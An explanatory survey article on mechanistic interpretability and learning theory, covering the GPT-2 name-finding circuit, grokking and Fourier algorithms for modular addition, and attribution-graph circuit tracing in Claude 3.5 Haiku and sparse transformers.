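# Mechanistic interpretability and the prospect of a unified theory of neural networks

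## What do mechanistic interpretability and neural network theory each try to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that examines the inside of a trained neural network to find out what it computes. Neural network theory, an older and more mathematical field, asks why training works and what it will produce. Both fields start from the fact that engineers write the training procedure but do not design the resulting network piece by piece. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

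### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. Each time the network runs on an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. The activations change with the input.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is the form of the formula, written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. The data are the training examples. The task is a number L(θ), the loss, which measures how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule fixes how the weights change, and in its plainest version it reads:

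θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the training steps. The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so subtracting it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The weights begin at random values. A language model usually trains on predicting the next piece of text, and its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.49 gives a loss of about 0.71, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11.

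Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, and Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. The components interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions, and no one has yet found a simple way to describe the data.

### One sentence through a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers, is a transformer, like most current language models. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually supplies "Mary", as a reader would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this.

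The text first splits into tokens, which here are the thirteen words and the comma. The network turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token and its position. This list is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after any layer is therefore a plain sum:

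stream = starting value + outputs of all attention layers so far + outputs of all MLP layers so far

This is convenient for anyone who wants to take the network apart, because each component's contribution is a separate term.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel (12 in GPT-2 small). A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at that position and every earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that key's position gets. The head then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions into the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the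 result back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which are then converted into probabilities.

In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found that some heads, active at the second "John", detect that this name has occurred before. Other heads carry that information to the final "to", where it changes the queries of a few late heads so that they give little weight to either "John". These late heads, called name movers, put their weight on the remaining name and copy it to the output. Together, the heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

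They established this by interfering with the network. Ablation means switching off a component to see what breaks. The crude way is to set its output to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual value, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name is present but removes which name it is. Patching replaces an activation with the one the same component produced on another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running the network on "the capital of France is", inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is", and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Patching can locate whatever carries the difference between the two inputs, but not what they share, such as the fact that the answer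 is a city.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers describe their findings mainly in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the attention heads that find Mary.

Researchers also study features with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, or subtract it, to see whether the network's behavior changes. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that makes chat models more or less likely to refuse a request, but they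 caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways the network represents refusal.

### Three aims

Understanding a neural network can mean explaining one behavior, reverse-engineering the whole trained network, or predicting what training will produce. The GPT-2 result shows how much these goals differ.

The circuit explains this one behavior well. Across 100,000 test sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of this to 26 attention heads. These are about 18% of the model's 144 heads, but the circuit includes only 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. The explanation still has gaps. Some heads do nothing for the task until the name movers are ablated, and then take over their job. Other heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The circuit also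 failed the hardest test Wang and colleagues set for it.

Knowing how the model succeeds also doesn't tell us when it will fail. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the same kind of sentence is roughly 80%, so about a fifth of its answers are wrong. The higher percentage measures something different, because it only compares two names. Sharkey and colleagues report a related problem with circuits in general: performance varies so much within a task that a circuit can match the network's average behavior and still describe individual inputs badly.

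Wang and colleagues reverse-engineered only part of GPT-2 small. Their explanation leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the explanation omits something necessary even for this one kind of sentence. It also doesn't cover anything else the model can do. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* nonetheless defends complete understanding as the goal, while other researchers have turned to more pragmatic work. Simon and colleagues describe the field as split into an ambitious and a pragmatic camp.

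The circuit describes the weights of a trained network. It can't be used to work out when during training the name movers formed, whether a different random start would lead to the same division of labor, or what change in the data would have prevented it. Success in theory doesn't explain circuits either. Theorists can now tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one without identifying any of the heads in either network.

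### The founding hypotheses

Much of the hope for reverse-engineering goes back to an essay from March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and they proposed three claims:

1. Features are the basic unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
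2. Weights connect features into circuits, and these too are open to rigorous study.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This is the universality claim.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims deliberately speculative and models them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

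Olah and colleagues had their best evidence for the first two claims. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. The weights leading into such a neuron from simpler curve detectors are positive along the shape of the curve and negative or near zero around it, so a reader can see from the weights how the neuron detects curves. Olah and colleagues also set such weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the original. But they also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things; one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 relationships. They suspected that the network was packing more features into a layer than the layer had neurons, which they called superposition.

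"Zoom In" had, by its own account, only anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors and one other kind of feature had turned up in several image networks. The paper suggests that circuits research could survive the failure of this claim, though in a reduced form. If the strongest version of universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If universality mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

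These claims have shaped the field but are not established facts. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses still lack rigorous proof, and they treat the link between features and directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. Their definition of a feature requires only some geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. The meaning of "circuit" has also changed. Olah and colleagues described circuits made of features, while Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads as the parts, which is much coarser, so two papers that each report a circuit may not explain the same amount.

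### What was still unsolved in 2025

Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, reviewed mechanistic interpretability in 2025. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal. In their account, reverse engineering means decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, the researcher revises the description or the decomposition.

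The first problem of method is how to decompose a network, because neurons, heads and layers all turn out to be poor units of analysis. The most popular alternative trains a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, but this loses a lot of information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million items, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The technique also doesn't explain how the weights produce the activations. A more basic conceptual problem is that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

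Researchers often describe a component by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common, but this often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space. Validation should catch such explanations, but Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They add that researchers have tended to choose tasks because they are easy to analyze, and that the field has not agreed on one network to study in depth, as biologists have studied the fruit fly.

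The proposed applications of mechanistic interpretability are monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, controlling their behavior more precisely, predicting what they will do in new situations or learn during training, making models faster and easier to train, and extracting scientific knowledge from networks that have found patterns people have not. These applications require very different amounts of understanding. A monitor may be useful even if it relies on a correlation that sometimes raises false alarms, but guaranteeing that a network contains no mechanism for some harmful behavior would require something close to a full decomposition of the network, which nobody has achieved. It is unclear how far existing findings apply to other architectures, since most of the work covers three families of models.

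The social questions are partly about standards. Researchers disagree over what interpretability is for and how to evaluate it, and they have often failed to compare its tools with simpler methods that do the same job. Regulators have few concrete ways to use knowledge of a model's internals. Modest progress is also easily overstated. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which Sharkey and colleagues say is false.

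They also look to theory for help. A theory that explained why networks do well on inputs they have never seen might also show how to divide networks into their natural parts. In their judgment, existing theories either had not produced mathematical objects that interpretability could easily use or had never been connected to interpretability.

### What a "unified theory" could mean

Researchers use "unified" for projects of very different scope. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, unify the study of how networks represent information, combining several lines of mathematics to explain why superposition arises and how to extract readable features from it. *Introducing PIRAMID* presents a research program that unifies methods, using theory to predict what structure a network can learn, interpretability tools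 to look for that structure, and artificial datasets with a known answer to test both. In the broadest sense, a unified theory would explain a network's training, internal structure, final weights and performance from shared principles.

Simon and colleagues come closest to proposing a theory in that largest sense. They argue that one is emerging, and they name it learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. They set it seven requirements:

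1. It should be fundamental, starting from a basic description of training. Assumptions about the weights may help along the way, but the theory must eventually explain them.
2. It should be mathematical and make unambiguous quantitative statements.
3. It should be predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check.
4. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture.
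5. It should be intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical complexity.
6. It should be useful to engineers, for example by reducing the trial and error in choosing settings such as the learning rate, by guiding the design of datasets, and by supporting safety work.
7. It should be humble, and explicit about where it stops applying.

"Comprehensive" does not mean exhaustive here. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that covers every detail to a map as large as the world, and they expect their own theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

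They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A third kind of study, closer to psychology, would deal with a model's abilities, personality and goals. Learning mechanics would help interpretability by working out when its usual assumptions hold, such as that features are directions and that each feature matters on only a few inputs. It would also explain how circuits form. Interpretability would in turn give theorists well-described phenomena to explain.

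Learning mechanics mainly describes coarse statistics, and Simon and colleagues accept that it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. A theory could arguably meet all seven requirements and still not identify which attention heads in GPT-2 small pick out Mary. Joining the two fields would require deriving particular features and circuits from the training process, which in turn requires a mathematical definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues list such a definition among ten open directions that they expect learning mechanics to be able to settle within a decade.

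## What does a fully understood network look like?

The closest thing to a fully understood neural network is a small one trained to add numbers modulo a prime. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With modulus 7, they run from 0 to 6 and then start over, so 5 + 4 gives 2. Researchers study this task because they already know the right answer for every possible input, so they only have to find out how the network computes it.

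### A network that learned late

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks of this kind could reach perfect accuracy on their training examples, do badly on other examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

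The modulus was 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on 30% of them. It was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps counteracting the shrinking. Within about 1,400 passes over the training examples, the network had memorized them. Its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until around pass 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

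### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. It does so at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus. The procedure is easiest to follow with p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4:

1. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each number's angle. At k = 1, the number 5 sits at about 257° and 4 at about 206°.
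2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values by a school identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its partner for the sine. Here that gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22. This is the cosine of 103°, the angle of the number 2.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights turn the result back by c's angle. The score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
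4. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies.

Sines and cosines at different frequencies are the building blocks of Fourier analysis, so researchers call this a Fourier algorithm. For 5 + 4 the scores are:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
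| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. If the network converted the k = 1 scores directly into probabilities, the answer 2 would get about 31%. Using all three frequencies would raise that to about 85%, because each wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another.

The problem is worse with 113 numbers, since they are much closer together on the circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961), but −0.56 at frequency 52. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four others, trained from different random starts, each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

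### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the waves in the weights were just a side effect by replacing parts of the network with what their explanation predicted. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Substituting the formula's values for those neurons raised the loss by only 3%. When they kept only the parts of the formula that depend on a + b, the loss fell by 77%. Deleting every Fourier component of the output scores except those of the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the neurons drive the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers.

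The addition network performed better when researchers removed the parts that its explanation left out. This is much better evidence than they have for the GPT-2 circuit that finds Mary, which omits MLP layers that the task needs.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues study the sudden jump in test accuracy by tracking two quantities through training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss, which they measured on the training examples, is the loss when those five are removed. Both changed gradually while test accuracy stayed nearly flat. The Fourier circuit formed after memorization, from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, but accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved during that time. Weight decay then removed the leftover memorization, and test accuracy jumped only during this cleanup. The networks did not grok without weight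 decay or some other form of regularization, and with enough training data they generalized without a delay. Nanda and colleagues still had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 above multiplies cosines and sines of the two inputs, which a transformer can naturally do in its attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon complicated this account in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where they studied a transformer whose attention is fixed and can't do this multiplication. They found a different procedure, which they named the pizza algorithm, and called the original the clock.

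The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. With modulus 7 and k = 1, the midpoints of 5 and 4, 1 and 1, 2 and 0, and 6 and 3 all lie on the same line through the center, and each pair adds up to 2 modulo 7. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, which requires absolute values rather than products. This works less well for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the center, where all the lines meet. The midpoint of 6 and 3 is only 0.22 from the center, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4.

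This weakness should make a pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues, working with modulus 59, saw this in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. As they increased attention from fixed to fully learned, networks switched rather sharply from the pizza method to the clock method.

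Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular embeddings. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed the split between clock and pizza networks. They took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and grouped all the neurons that shared a frequency, instead of examining neurons one at a time. In both the clock network and the pizza network, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They found the same similarity statistically across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded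 that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

Researchers still accept the circle, the handful of frequencies and the final cosine scores, but they dispute the middle step, where the network combines the two angles into one. Most of the ablations from 2023 couldn't have settled this, because they tested the neurons' outputs and the final scores, which more than one way of combining the angles can produce. If researchers can still disagree about a one-layer network years later, they have to take seriously the possibility that several explanations fit the same network when it is larger.

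### Rotations or cosets?

A parallel dispute concerned whether the algorithm extends beyond addition. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them such that every combination can be undone. The shuffles of a deck of cards form another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn any group in the same way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, just as the addition network represents numbers as rotations.

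Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under identical conditions but interpreted the weights differently. In their account, the networks use cosets, families of elements that share a property, such as all the shuffles that put the ace on top. A network can find the right shuffle by determining which cosets contain it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to bring all of these findings under one description. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use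 in this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. In the table for 5 + 4, for example, frequency 1 gives positive scores only to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 only to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 only to 0, 2 and 4. The only number in all three sets is 2.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron's input with fitted sine waves and keep 100% accuracy, but transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. They also proved that randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones if the number of frequencies is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number used by trained networks grew at close to this rate. When the modulus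 was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

The unification works by ignoring how each network computes its waves, so clock and pizza count as two versions of one algorithm. For now, the unification is still a conjecture for groups between modular addition and permutations. McCracken and colleagues also couldn't explain why a network with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learns every available frequency (about half as many as the modulus), while one with a second hidden layer or learned input codes uses only a handful.

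### Deriving the network from its training

All of this work starts from a trained network. Theorists have instead asked whether the data and the learning rule make Fourier features inevitable in the same networks.

Morwani and colleagues gave an early answer by considering only where training might end, not the training process. They proved that a network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its weights needs neurons at every frequency to achieve the widest possible margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong one. This explains why the Fourier solution is a good one. But the proof uses a non-standard measure of weight size, requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for modulus 113), and doesn't show that training reaches this solution.

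Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, followed the path of training itself, for two-layer networks whose weights start out very small. At first every neuron is dormant, too weak to affect the output. Each one adjusts to increase its utility, defined as

U(θ) = average over inputs of ⟨f(x; θ), r(x)⟩

where θ stands for the neuron's weights, f is its contribution to the output, and r is the residual, meaning the part of the correct output that the network doesn't yet produce. Utility is high when the neuron points at something still missing. A tiny neuron turns toward a useful direction much faster than it grows, so the loss stays flat for a while. Then one neuron becomes large enough to matter, the loss drops, the active neurons readjust, and the remaining dormant ones face a new residual.

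For modular addition with a quadratic nonlinearity, this method predicts that the network learns frequencies in order of their strength in the vector that encodes the numbers, starting with the strongest. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) sets these strengths by hand in its experiments so that the network learns features one after another, though it may never learn features whose strength is too low. The general method is an approximation. Kunin and colleagues proved it exact only for a simpler kind of network, and only as the starting weights shrink to zero.

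In the usual setup, however, each number is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1. Such a list contains all frequencies equally, so it doesn't determine which one a neuron learns. According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, that depends on the neuron's random starting weights, which contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out relatively large and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already nearly in step. The larger it gets, the faster it grows, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron. They call this a lottery and proved it for small starting weights. In their experiments with modulus 23, all 512 neurons ended up with one frequency each, and together they covered all 11 frequencies.

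They also worked out how the neurons combine, and the result is messier than the table above. Each neuron's contribution is biased. In the ideal case, with a quadratic nonlinearity and every frequency equally represented, most of the bias cancels, but the wrong answers you get by doubling either input still score too high. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets a score proportional to 2.5, while 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) get 0.75 and all the others get −1. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights widen its lead.

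He and colleagues took the Fourier description as given and then analyzed how it develops. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, removed that assumption. If the first number is fixed at x, each second number y goes with exactly one answer, y + x. As a matrix, that relation is a shift by x places. Shifts can be applied in any order with the same result, and it follows mathematically that one set of vectors suits all of them, in the sense that each shift only multiplies such a vector by a number. Those vectors are the Fourier waves. Since the shift matrices govern the leading terms of the early gradient, each frequency evolves almost independently of the others:

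du/dt ≈ C·w·v̄ − λu

Here u, v and w are complex numbers giving the strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output. The bar marks the conjugate, C is a constant, and λ is the amount of weight decay. The equations for v and w have the same form. Each strength grows with the product of the other two and decays in proportion to itself, so a neuron that starts too weak dies out. In an experiment with 10% wrong labels, a network without weight decay memorized everything and got no unseen sums right. With moderate decay it generalized without fitting the wrong labels, and with twice as much it failed to learn.

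These results hold only under certain conditions. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that a network with one neuron and no weight decay has a positive probability of never settling on one frequency. The neuron can switch off permanently, or it can stay active and memorize a single sum. In both cases its weights spread evenly over all frequencies. So the learning rule and the data don't guarantee that every neuron learns Fourier features, although they favor these features in wide networks.

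The approach has also been extended beyond addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training picks out irreducible representations, the smallest matrix versions of a group, for groups in general. This supports Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, at least for individual neurons. Theories that ignore the task are less accurate. Neural collapse, a general account of classifiers, predicts that a network will spread p possible answers over p − 1 dimensions, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition arrange them in a two-dimensional circle.

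### What a language model lacks

Modular addition was tractable partly because the task was fully known. Nanda and colleagues could write down the correct function and run the network on all 12,769 inputs, so they could fully check any claim about it. For a language model, no one can list the possible inputs or write a formula for the right continuation. Researchers can get closer to the modular addition case by choosing a narrow task, as with the Mary and John sentences, but then they understand only how the model does that task.

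The network was also tiny, yet analyzing it took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought that larger models would require automated methods. Even GPT-2 small has far more attention heads, and its circuits use heads that the model also uses for other tasks.

The exact symmetry of the task probably mattered most. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b never changes the answer, which is why sines and cosines are the right way to read the weights. The derivation by Wang, Yao and colleagues also starts from this symmetry. Modular multiplication shows how much depends on knowing the symmetry. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* and found all frequencies in use and no clear sparse pattern. But multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7,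 every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Doshi and colleagues found these exponents, called discrete logarithms, in weights they derived for the task, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to transformers. The waves are regular only when the numbers are ordered by exponent. Language has no known symmetry that holds exactly across all text, so researchers studying a language model have to discover which directions in its activations are meaningful before they can work out what the model does with them.

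## How much of a large language model can be traced?

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding meaningful units inside a language model and mapping how they affect one another on a given prompt. It gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

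### Building an attribution graph

The method relies on a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate MLP layers using units that are rarely active and often easy to label. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder reproduces the whole step from an MLP layer's input to its output, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. They proceed as follows:

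1. Train the transcoder. Each unit takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, hence the name "cross-layer transcoder". Training penalizes errors in the imitation and also penalizes having many units active at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
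2. Substitute it for the MLP layers. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output on the prompt, add a correction, called an error node. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model.
3. Hold attention fixed. Record how much weight each attention head gives to each position on this prompt, and treat those numbers as constants. The input to any unit is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier units, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.
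4. Calculate the contributions. The direct effect of unit s on a later unit t is a × w, where a is the activation of s, and w adds up every path from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.
5. Prune. Keep only the nodes and connections that matter most for the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of the behavior explained by 20%.
6. Intervene. Change a group of units in the original model, and check whether the other units and the output respond as predicted.

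The first five steps produce an attribution graph. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the units by looking at texts that activate them, then group units with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas. Units for the word "capital" activate units that promote naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas units to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

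Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas units, the Texas units became less active, the units for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the units for naming a capital, it answered with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which units represented California, and activated those in the original prompt while inhibiting the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

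The method can also show computations that are harder to guess. When Haiku is asked to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it activates units for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it writes the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" makes it end the line with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

Haiku also adds differently from the small networks trained only on modular addition. For 36 + 59, one group of units works out the last digit while others estimate the sum, and the two results combine to give 95. Suppressing the units for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if both last digits were 9. Suppressing the units for 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91.

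Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels on arithmetic, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes, such as labeling a unit as detecting any sum ending in 5 when it detects only a 6 and a 9 in the last digits. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, are probably less reliable.

### What the graphs leave out

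Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the one-quarter success rate overstates how much of the model they traced. Another measure is the error left by the transcoder, which averaged 21.7% across layers for Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer research model. Without the corrections in step 2, the best transcoder for the smaller model led to the same next token as the model itself on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded the easiest cases, where the model was at least 80% confident.

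On some prompts, the errors hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

The substitute may also produce the same output as the model through a different mechanism. The influence of one unit on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the first unit in the real model. But when researchers made the same change in the model and in its substitute, the effects matched reasonably well one layer later and then diverged. The explanations may therefore be broadly right but wrong in some details, especially over long chains of steps.

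The most serious omission is why attention heads move information from one position and not another. The graphs include the information moved, but not the reason for the choice of position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that a head found the word that had followed "Aunt" the last time. Researchers had already explained this behavior in much smaller models with older methods. The GPT-2 circuit that finds Mary also works largely by changing where heads attend, so an attribution graph of this type would miss much of it.

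In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al.) addressed this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the graphs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes this as progress but says that it doesn't usually yield simple attention circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads. Also in July 2025, Anthropic released a new kind of transcoder built from sparse mixtures of linear transforms, along with a study of how transcoders can misrepresent a model's mechanism.

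Other researchers can now use the method through a software library that Anthropic released in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, the library supports open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and several groups have since re-implemented the method.

### Training a network to be readable

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided the need for a substitute by training transformers that are easier to interpret. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

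The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on the training data.

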